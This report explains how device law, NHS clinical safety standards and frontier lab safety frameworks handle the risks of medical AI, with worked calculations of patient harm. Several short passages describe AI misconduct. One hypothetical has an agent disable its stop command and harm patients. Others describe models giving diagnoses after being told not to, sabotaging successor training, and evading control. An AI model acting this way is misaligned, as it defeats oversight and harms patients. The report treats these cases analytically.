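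For this reason, ISO 14971 has a clause on risks arising from risk control measures. The maker has to check whether a control introduces new hazards or affects previously assessed risks, and deal with any such problems. In this example, the safeguard may well still be worth having, since needless referrals would rarely be as dangerous as a missed heart attack. The maker could also look for a more selective safeguard, such as one that asks about specific danger signs before referring anyone.

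### Where an open-ended model strains the method

The calculation assumes that the maker knows what people will use the app for, can quantify each step, and controls the product it has assessed. Any of these assumptions may be false for an app built on a general-purpose model.

The maker cannot list every use in advance, because people can type anything. The model may also go beyond its task without being asked. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisory committee, describes software that is supposed to summarise a patient's visit but adds a diagnosis that nobody had raised. It also describes an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs. The FDA would normally treat such an app as low-risk, but a version with generative AI might go on to recommend a different combination as treatment.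 In each case the output goes beyond the intended use, although the maker's description of the product has not changed.

Makers could use language models to help list hazards, but the models would probably help least with rare hazards, where help is most needed because these can be the most severe. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using language models for safety engineering and found that the models quickly produced useful candidate hazards, but also produced duplicates and missed rare hazards.

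The probabilities depend on the users as well as the model. The 5% in the example would change if people described their symptoms differently, and the 40% depends on how much they trust the answer. Suppose a better model cuts wrong reassurance from 5% to 3%, but users trust it more and the share who follow its advice rises from 40% to 70%. Of 300 people wrongly reassured, 210 would stay at home and 21 would suffer serious harm, one more than before. The product would be slightly more dangerous even though the model was more accurate.

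Conventional devices have this problem too. As Gangopadhyay and colleagues point out, the danger from an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into the body at a set rate, depends on the patient's sensitivity and on whether a nurse enters the wrong dose under time pressure. A pump maker can watch nurses use the pump and test what happens when they make likely errors. The maker of a chat app can do the same with sample users, but people might type a far wider range of things into the app than nurses might enter into a pump.

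The third difficulty is that the device maker usually does not own the model. The FDA compares this with the older practice of using off-the-shelf software in devices, where the maker generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. The maker may be unable to find out how the developer trained the model or what data it used. At the time of the November 2024 briefing, the FDA had not authorised any AI-enabled device with an "unlocked" model, meaning one that continues to learn after release.

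Monitoring after sale can catch some of what the first analysis missed, but Heart Helper's maker would see the conversations and seldom learn what happened to people afterwards. Even when injuries are reported, the cause may be unclear. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite TruDi, a surgical navigation system. After AI-supported functions were added, there were reports of incorrect localisation and injuries to patients, but those reports did not identify the AI as the cause.

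Makers have little official help in adapting the method. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, but excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI. Makers of the excluded devices still have to follow ISO 14971. They miss only advice, because the guidance adds no requirements for the devices it covers. According to its final draft, the guidance gives examples of hazards and lists the expertise a risk team should have.

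### The proposal to walk backward

Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt examine these problems under EU device law in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. They call the usual process "forward-walking" because the maker defines the intended use first and derives everything else from it. Their example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes, then asks a language model questions about them. The paper identifies three tensions between this tool and the forward-walking process.

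The tool's users help determine its intended use. The maker may intend it to look for lung cancer, but if a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess and it answers, it becomes a tool for lung disease in general. Its answer may also lean towards what the doctor already suspects, especially if the notes leave something out.

Training a tool to be accurate about medicine may not stop it from making errors about a particular patient. Suppose it invents symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the patient's notes, and then wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Reviewers can train the model not to make false statements about medicine, but its description of pneumonia may be accurate even though this patient does not have it. More training on lung disease might also enable the tool to answer more kinds of question without stopping it from inventing symptoms.

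The maker would then struggle to say how large the remaining risk is. Onitiu and colleagues expect makers to rate these invented statements by severity alone, because makers cannot estimate how likely they are. Treating each one as the worst case will make the tool look unusable, but rating them as mild because they are a normal feature of language models will understate the danger.

New uses can emerge after a product is sold. A tool assessed for one group of patients may start giving answers about another, and the maker may need a new assessment if the intended use has changed. Existing monitoring concentrates on malfunctions and serious injuries, but a language model can give a bad answer without malfunctioning.

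The paper probably overstates the break with existing practice. ISO 14971 already requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, which van Vroonhoven takes to include deliberate off-label use. It also requires them to assess the risks that controls create. A maker could estimate how often the tool invents symptoms by comparing a few thousand of its answers with the notes, although the estimate would hold only for notes and questions like those in the sample. The paper also describes the model as learning new conditions while in use, but a deployed language model normally keeps the same parameters until its developer updates it, so most new uses would come from the users or from an update.

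One proposal is that makers "walk backward" by first exploring what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and only then deciding on the intended use. A maker would have to define which questions the product can handle and how users need to phrase them, document what each safeguard improves and worsens, and monitor the risks that no safeguard removes. This would add to the present process without removing any of its steps.

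In the Heart Helper example, a maker walking forward measures one error rate, 5%, for "adults with symptoms", while a maker walking backward tries out many kinds of user and question before settling on that description. Suppose it finds that 9,000 of the 10,000 emergencies involve people who describe their symptoms clearly, and the app wrongly reassures 3% of them, or 270. The other 1,000 involve people who give vague descriptions, and the app wrongly reassures 23% of them, or 230. The total is still 500, but nearly half the errors come from the tenth of emergencies with vague descriptions.

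The maker could then require the app to ask a set of questions whenever a description is vague. If this reduced the error rate in that group to 3%, the app would wrongly reassure 300 people in all, and serious harms would fall from 20 to 12 a month. The general safeguard reduced harms by more, but this one might lead to far fewer needless referrals because the app would be no more cautious with people who describe their symptoms clearly. The maker might also find out how often parents ask about babies, and either test the app on those questions or block them.

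So the exploration would help the maker choose better safeguards and write a more realistic intended use. The maker would still need studies of real users to learn how many follow the advice and how many come to harm. The proposal also gives no rule for when to stop exploring, and a safety team could continue indefinitely if the model can answer almost any question. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only what the device maker should do, and that the maker would need better documentation from the companies that supply its models.

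### Planned changes and surprise ones

Suppliers' updates matter because a safety case describes a particular version of a product. In the United States, a maker generally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pump better than software that its maker wants to improve every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each one. UpDoc's plan, for example, requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic.

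The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a three-part plan that describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version, the FDA advised makers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify and validate, and to link each one to a test with pass criteria set in advance. It also recommended that makers warn users on the label that updates may change how the device performs.

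Heart Helper's maker might plan to retrain its danger-sign checker every three months on newly reviewed conversations. The plan would set limits for wrong reassurance and needless referral, and require the maker to test each new version on cases not used in training. A version that passed could go to users without another FDA review. If the maker released a version that failed, it would violate the plan, and in the FDA's view that would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". The agency could then go to court to have the product seized or its sale stopped.

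This works because the maker decides what will change and when. If a lab updates the underlying model without notice, the maker can't describe or test the change before it reaches users, and may not even notice it. Suppose the update raises wrong reassurance from 1% to 2%, doubling serious harms from 4 to 8 a month. In a routine check of 100 simulated emergencies, the maker would expect about one error before the update and two after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases it would expect about 10 and 20, which is much easier to spot, but it would have to run the larger check often enough to catch the change early.

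A contract that fixes the model version would solve part of the problem. The maker could then test a new version before switching to it, and might include the switch in its plan. But the plan would still have to be specific about a successor model that may not exist when the FDA reviews the plan. If the lab retires the old version, the maker has to switch by the lab's deadline or withdraw the product.

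In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' foundation models, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options range from documenting a change in the maker's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation first, and predetermined plans are one possible mechanism for changes that the maker can anticipate. The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which a lab could give the agency confidential information about its model, for use in reviewing devices built on that model. That could help with the lack of information about training, but nobody would learn about an update from a file that described the previous version.

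The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) discusses competency testing of generative devices, which the agency says would combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation. All of this is at an early stage. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

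### What device risk management leaves out

Device law does not require the maker of a general assistant with no medical purpose to estimate how many heart attacks the assistant misses, even if it handles far more symptom conversations than Heart Helper. ISO allows companies to apply the standard to other products, so a lab could make the same calculation voluntarily. The lab would have better data than most device makers on what users ask and how its model replies, though probably not on what users do next.

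The standard also excludes decisions about whether to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. A maker can show that a diagnostic tool's risks are acceptable for its intended use, but a doctor still has to judge whether to rely on it for a patient with chest pain. A hospital may also keep its own hazard log.

The method also mostly leaves out misuse that has nothing to do with patients. Suppose someone asks Heart Helper for help making a biological weapon, and the general-purpose model behind it can give it. The standard's definition of harm would include the victims, since it covers injury to anyone. But makers only have to consider misuse they can reasonably foresee, which usually excludes sabotage. Van Vroonhoven notes that this is not a fixed rule, because makers can foresee some deliberate attacks, such as hackers breaking into a device. The maker of a symptom app would be much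 less likely to list weapons as a hazard than hacking, and neither its clinical experts nor its test cases would equip it to assess them.

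## What must a hospital or clinician check before using such a model?

Clinical governance covers the decisions that device law leaves to hospitals and doctors. The usual definition comes from Gabriel Scally and Liam Donaldson's *Clinical governance and the drive for quality improvement in the new NHS in England* (1998), which describes it as a framework through which NHS organisations are accountable for continuously improving their services and safeguarding high standards of care. In practice, senior leaders are responsible for quality as well as budgets, and staff audit their results against agreed standards. The organisation also investigates injuries and near misses, trains its staff, and acts when someone's work falls below professional standards.

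Clinical governance covers the care patients actually receive, and a hospital can use a cleared device unsafely. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that lists possible causes of long-standing chest pain in clinic patients, and the tool does this well. A tired emergency doctor on a night shift uses it for someone whose pain began an hour ago, and reads the list before looking at the ECG. The device has not malfunctioned and its maker has broken no rule. The hospital could have prevented the mistake by restricting who can open the tool, or by training the night staff.

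*Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) says that a hospital planning to use a language model first needs a contract that stops the supplier from keeping patients' data or training on it. The hospital must also decide whether the intended use is decision support, which would probably make the tool a medical device. It should then test whether the answers are accurate, consistent, faithful to the patient's record, traceable to a source and free of harmful bias. Accuracy includes following the hospital's own policies, which no general medical exam would test.

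England has had safety standards for ordinary health software since 2009, so it is an exception to Workum and colleagues' claim that no laws or guidelines ensure safe use when the tool is not decision support.

### England's two safety standards

DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them, including hospitals, GP practices and care providers. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so they can cover a tool that only writes notes. They resemble ISO 14971 but, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service explains, they deal only with risks to patients and require a clinical safety officer.

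The clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker. The maker's officer oversees a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the maker has done about it, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its use. The hospital asks for these documents and then produces its own, because its staff, patients and other software may create hazards the maker did not consider. The hospital's officer must sign off the system before it goes live, and the hospital must record what residual risk it will accept on its patients' behalf.

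The current versions of both standards date from 2018. The consultation for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) ran from 29 June to 11 September, and revised standards have not yet been published. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory standards, but they identified AI as a gap and thought the checks on compliance were too weak.

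NHS bodies must "have regard to" the present standards, so calling them "mandatory" slightly overstates the law. The duty generally means that NHS bodies must take the standards into account and need a good reason to depart from them. Parliament changed this duty to "must comply" from July 2025 and extended it to IT suppliers from February 2026. But NHS England expects to use the new powers for future revisions, so the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions.

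NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds more specific checks for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Users must review and approve whatever the product writes before anyone acts on it. The organisation should test the product with different accents and collect its own monitoring data instead of relying on the maker's. A pilot can last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from the rules. The guidance also warns that a user's typed instruction could lead a scribe to suggest diagnoses, which may be outside its intended purpose.

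NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse the products, so a place on the registry is not proof to a hospital that a scribe is safe. In *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026), Yvette Khozam, chief pharmacy information officer at two NHS trusts in Essex, objects that the NHS is expanding the use of scribes under data security standards set in 2016.

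### One entry in a hazard log

Suppose a GP practice wants to use an AI scribe. A patient who came in about a sore knee mentions that his chest feels tight on the stairs, and the draft note leaves this out. The practice's clinical safety officer might record the hazard as follows, using a five-by-five matrix common in the NHS that combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5.

| Part of the entry | What the officer might write |
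|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a symptom that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | The model leaves out a passing remark, or the microphone misses it |
| Possible harm | The next doctor does not investigate, and the patient dies of a heart attack |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Controls | The GP reviews every note before saving it; staff compare a sample of notes with recordings each month |
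| Residual risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |

A score of 3 is undesirable, and the practice should accept it only if the risk cannot practicably be reduced further. The officer has to argue that the controls make the harm less likely, because they do not make a heart attack less severe. A likelihood of "low" would still give a score of 3, so the likelihood has to be lower than that. The entry therefore depends on the claim that GPs will notice nearly every important omission.

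The officer could look for evidence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers work at Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. They tried 18 configurations of a language model on 25 mock GP consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the consultation did not support. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained something clinically relevant that the notes left out. The doctors classed 44% of the invented statements and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

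These percentages sound small, but a consultation contains many sentences. With one of the better prompts, the 25 notes had 10 major omissions between them. At that rate, a practice with 1,000 consultations a month would start with 400. If GPs caught 90% of them, 40 would reach the records, and if they caught half, 200 would. Suppose one in 200 of the uncorrected omissions led to serious harm. The practice would then see one such harm every five months in the first case and one a month in the second. It would be hard to defend "very low" in either. (Newer models may well omit less, and real consultations may differ from mock ones.)

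Doctors also leave things out when they write notes themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found at least one error and four omissions in the average human note. The better prompt produced about 3.4 omissions per note, including minor ones, so the scribe might leave the practice no worse off. The hazard log entry has no line for this comparison. An officer who considered only the new hazard could reject a tool that was an improvement. The opposite mistake, assuming that the old notes were worse without checking any, is probably at least as common.

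The same experiments show why the practice should reopen the entry after an update. The researchers added a step meant to help, in which the software extracted a list of facts before writing the note. Compared with an earlier prompt on the same consultations, major invented statements rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A practice that knew only the product's name and version might not know that its supplier had made such a change.

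The monthly comparison also needs recordings. NHS England suggests that buyers ask how long the supplier keeps audio and transcripts for audit. Deleting both as soon as the GP saves the note is good for privacy, but then nobody can later find out what the note omitted.

Published research gives an officer only limited help with the estimates. Of the 30 studies reviewed in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, six analysed how the models failed and only one examined risks to patients. Published rates of invented content run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such studies. That range is too wide to put into a hazard log without local testing. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts an established engineering method to clinical text. The method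 lists the ways a process can fail and ranks them by seriousness.

If an omission harms someone, the practice should report it to the manufacturer, the body that commissions its services and the national learning system, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. But staff can report only what they notice, and a missing sentence is easy to overlook. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has announced an investigation into AI scribes in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* and expects to publish its report in summer 2027. It has already found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that new risks are being identified.

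In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026), Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, defends the two standards as the right instrument. But he argues that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement, and that safety officers lack the time, authority and protection to do their job. An officer would need all of these to rate the residual risk at 3 and refuse to sign.

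### The American arrangement

The United States has no equivalent of DCB0160 for hospitals. The closest thing is voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) announced its partnership with CHAI in June 2025, aiming to spread good practice to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. They published their *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* on 17 September, and CHAI (2025) presented it as a basis for health systems' internal governance.

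The Joint Commission's guidance has seven elements. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists governance structures, patient privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. The other two are risk and bias assessment and staff training. Hospitals should test a tool on their own patients and records before deploying it, and keep monitoring it afterward. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* notes that hospitals can fit this work to their resources.

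*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. A hospital can currently ignore it and keep its accreditation. The guidance would matter far more if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, which most American hospitals would find it hard to do without. The Joint Commission and CHAI planned to follow the guidance with playbooks in 2025 and 2026 and with a certification programme, which 24x7 reported would also be voluntary.

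Under US privacy law, a hospital that sends identifiable patient information to an outside company generally needs a business associate agreement, a contract that obliges the company to protect the information. Consumer chatbot accounts usually come without one. Leaving out names may not be enough. Weatherhead and colleagues point out that the rules on removing identifiers also require that the hospital does not know the remaining details could identify someone. A doctor who types in a patient's age, rare infection and unusual antibiotic may not meet that condition.

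In both countries, doctors also have their own duty of care. They must treat patients with reasonable professional skill whatever the model suggests, so the doctor in the chest-pain example has to check the suggestion against the heart tracing, the blood tests and the patient's account. It also helps to write down a provisional diagnosis before asking the model, because doctors can more easily disagree with its answer when they already have their own. Doctors cannot learn from these checks how often the model misses heart attacks. Measuring that would take hundreds of cases with known outcomes, which a hospital might be able to assemble but an individual doctor could not.

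### Do hospitals test, and do doctors notice?

American hospitals were testing their AI unevenly even before general-purpose models became common. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias. A predictive model gives one kind of answer, which staff can compare with what happened to the patient. A chatbot's free text is much harder to score, so the equivalent figures for general-purpose models may be lower.

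In a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, which Weatherhead and colleagues cite, only 29% thought their institution performed well on AI governance. The survey measured opinion, and some of the clinicians may not have known what their institution did.

Many staff also use tools that nobody at work has checked. In the Royal College of General Practitioners' survey, 15% of GPs did so. A larger figure, 76% of healthcare professionals across 21 countries, is the share who had ever used ChatGPT, and it does not separate unapproved clinical use from approved or private use.

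Banning these tools might reduce the risk to privacy, but it could also discourage staff from admitting mistakes they made with them. A hospital that provides an approved alternative is more likely to learn what its doctors ask. The alternative still has to be convenient, because a doctor who can get an answer from a phone in ten seconds may not log in to something slower.

Once a hospital has approved a tool, most safeguards depend on someone reading the output carefully. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation that tested this. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor addressed all four errors. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. The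 study was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients, though they would probably also have less time.

An experiment in radiology suggests that expertise only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. The percentages should not be used directly in the scribe's hazard log, because the radiologists were shown suggested categories for images rather than paragraphs of text, but the message study found an effect in the same direction.

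If a hospital relies on a clinician to review every output, it has to measure how much that review reduces risk. It could plant a few known errors in test cases and count how many its staff correct. If they correct a third, the review removes a third of the errors that reach them. Device engineers would expect such a shortfall, because they rank measures that depend on people's attention below changes to the design.

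A better-designed scribe could make errors easier to see by linking each sentence of the note to the part of the conversation it came from, as Workum and colleagues recommend for summaries of patient records. These links would help a GP catch an invented symptom. They would help less with omissions, because an omitted symptom has no sentence in the note to link. The scribe might therefore separately list symptoms that the patient mentioned but the note left out.

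### What a hospital cannot see, and what only it can see

Most hospitals that buy a tool built on a proprietary model cannot inspect its training data, so they cannot know whether the model was trained on data from patients like theirs, or on the test questions they might use to evaluate it. The strongest general-purpose models run on their suppliers' systems, as Workum and colleagues note, so a hospital usually cannot freeze a version on its own servers. It can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes to the model, but a small hospital has little bargaining power over a frontier lab, and the company it buys from may itself be a customer of the lab.

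Small providers also have trouble finding people to do the testing. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors, more than most GP practices employ, to check their 450 notes. Rare errors require larger samples. If a practice checks 100 notes and finds no wrong drug doses, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 in 1,000. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need to check about 3,000 notes and find no errors. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, and an update could make the result out of date. NHS England asked in its consultation how the guidance could better support small organisations, and how to apply the standards when many of them use similar technology. Practices could share test results, for instance, but each would still have to check its own setup.

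The lab or the product's maker should probably test general medical accuracy, since it would need to do so only once. But only the practice is in a position to find out whether the model is safe in its own rooms. The lab cannot see whether the practice's GPs read the drafts before approving them. It also does not know that the local hospital has changed its chest-pain pathway, or that the microphone in one room misses half of what patients say. A model that did well in the lab's tests could still be unsafe in that room. If the practice finds a problem, it can fix the microphone or stop using the scribe, but it cannot retrain the model.

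NHS England says its scribing guidance is not meant for individuals who use tools without workplace supervision. A doctor who asks a chatbot about chest pain from a personal account still has professional duties and an employer that could act if it found out. No employer oversees a patient who asks the same chatbot at home, and no safety officer has written a hazard log for the conversation.

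## What counts as a safety failure under a frontier lab's framework?

The lab whose model answers that patient has a safety process, and parts of it are demanding, but it exists to prevent catastrophes. A lab fails under its frontier safety framework if, for instance, it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon and its safeguards would not stop the novice. If the same model tells thousands of people with heart attacks to rest, the lab has a serious problem but has not broken its framework.

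Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

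### From threat scenario to release

The labs follow much the same sequence, which is clearest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company starts by choosing threat scenarios, specific accounts of how a model could contribute to an extreme harm. In one, people with only basic technical training make a biological weapon with a model's help.

OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each scenario. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help towards a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

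OpenAI next tests the model, starting with automated tests. Scores fixed in advance indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. For more evidence, the company can commission laboratory studies or bring in outside experts. To find out the most the model can do, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound because someone may later get more out of the model. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

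If a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and cut off people who misuse it, or restrict some abilities to trusted users. It also protects the model against theft. Separate safeguards address the possibility that the model itself acts against people's wishes. OpenAI then judges the remaining risk. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

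Much of this would be familiar to a device engineer, but the main difference is the starting point. A device maker looks for every hazard in the intended use, including minor ones, whereas a frontier lab starts with a few extreme outcomes and looks for abilities that could lead to them. That first step excludes the case of the person with chest pain before any testing begins.

A lab could not fix this just by adding chest pain to the list, because a capability test measures the model at its best, while a patient's safety depends on how often the model does badly. Suppose a model diagnoses heart attacks as well as a cardiologist when it has a full description, but wrongly reassures one in twenty people who describe the pain vaguely. Testers looking for its maximum ability would give it an excellent score. Getting better at diagnosis also usually makes a model safer for patients, whereas people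 who assess weapons risks worry more as a model gets better at biology. For medicine, a lab would need to set a limit on errors in realistic conversations rather than on capability.

### The people who decide

Every three to six months, internal experts at Anthropic draft a Risk Report covering all publicly released models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

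OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews tests and safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or conclude that the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

Under these frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is safe enough, and no outsider has to approve it. In the EU, a notified body would have to certify Heart Helper, the hypothetical symptom app, before its maker could sell it. Anthropic requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.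 Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

Outsiders can have trouble finding out even who does the safety work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

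The labs can also change what they promise. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic may therefore justify a release partly on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

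OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

The argument about competitors has some force, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on what the least careful company does. Device law also allows products to be compared, as with the insulin app UpDoc, but the FDA had some control over the product UpDoc was compared with, whereas a lab can compare its model with a competitor's that no one has approved.

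### The definitions side by side

"Catastrophic" and "severe" mean different things in different documents. In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind ties its thresholds, called critical capability levels, to severe harm without giving a number. California has put a definition into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025.

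| Document | Harm | Abilities or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
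| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm, with no number | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misaligned models |
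| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Weapons help; autonomous cyberattacks and certain crimes; evading control |

An accident that killed 200 people would exceed the figure in one of OpenAI's two documents and fall far short of that in the other. Anthropic gives no figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

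One of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds covers help to people with basic technical training, and the other covers help that replaces scarce experts. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and whose actions could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic thinks this applies mostly to AI used inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. A model would cross the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research seemed likely to have doubled the pace of progress.

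### Could medical errors ever be a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, so its definition of that term determines what the frameworks have to cover. According to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, the main part of the definition is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the casualties or damage in the table. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does something the bill lists.

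*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* sums up the list as help with weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control. More exactly, the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
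- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a model wrongly reassures 60 people who are having heart attacks, in different cities over a year, and all of them die. These deaths would not meet the definition, because 60 unconnected conversations are not a single incident.

A faulty update is harder to classify. Suppose a lab releases an update that makes its model more likely to attribute chest pain in women to anxiety. Within a week, 60 women who would otherwise have gone to hospital have died or suffered serious injury. The Act does not define how closely connected harms must be to form a single incident, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the update was a single incident because the harms had one cause and happened within a week.

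The update would still not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because giving a mistaken answer is not on the list. The closest entry is conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A person who carelessly gave such advice might, in a bad case, be charged with involuntary manslaughter, but the Act lists murder, which requires malice, and not manslaughter. The update would not qualify even if it had killed 60,000 people.

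Following an instruction badly is not usually what people mean by a model evading control. In the experiment by Weissman and colleagues, models gave specific diagnoses and treatments after the researchers had told them not to. Counting that as evading control would stretch the phrase to include nearly every software bug.

A medical disaster could meet the definition. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent adjust drug orders, and when staff try to stop it, the agent disables the stop command and harms 60 patients. The Act would plausibly treat this as catastrophic because it is a single incident of a model evading its user's control. It would not count if the agent had made the same changes because of an ordinary error and stopped when told to.

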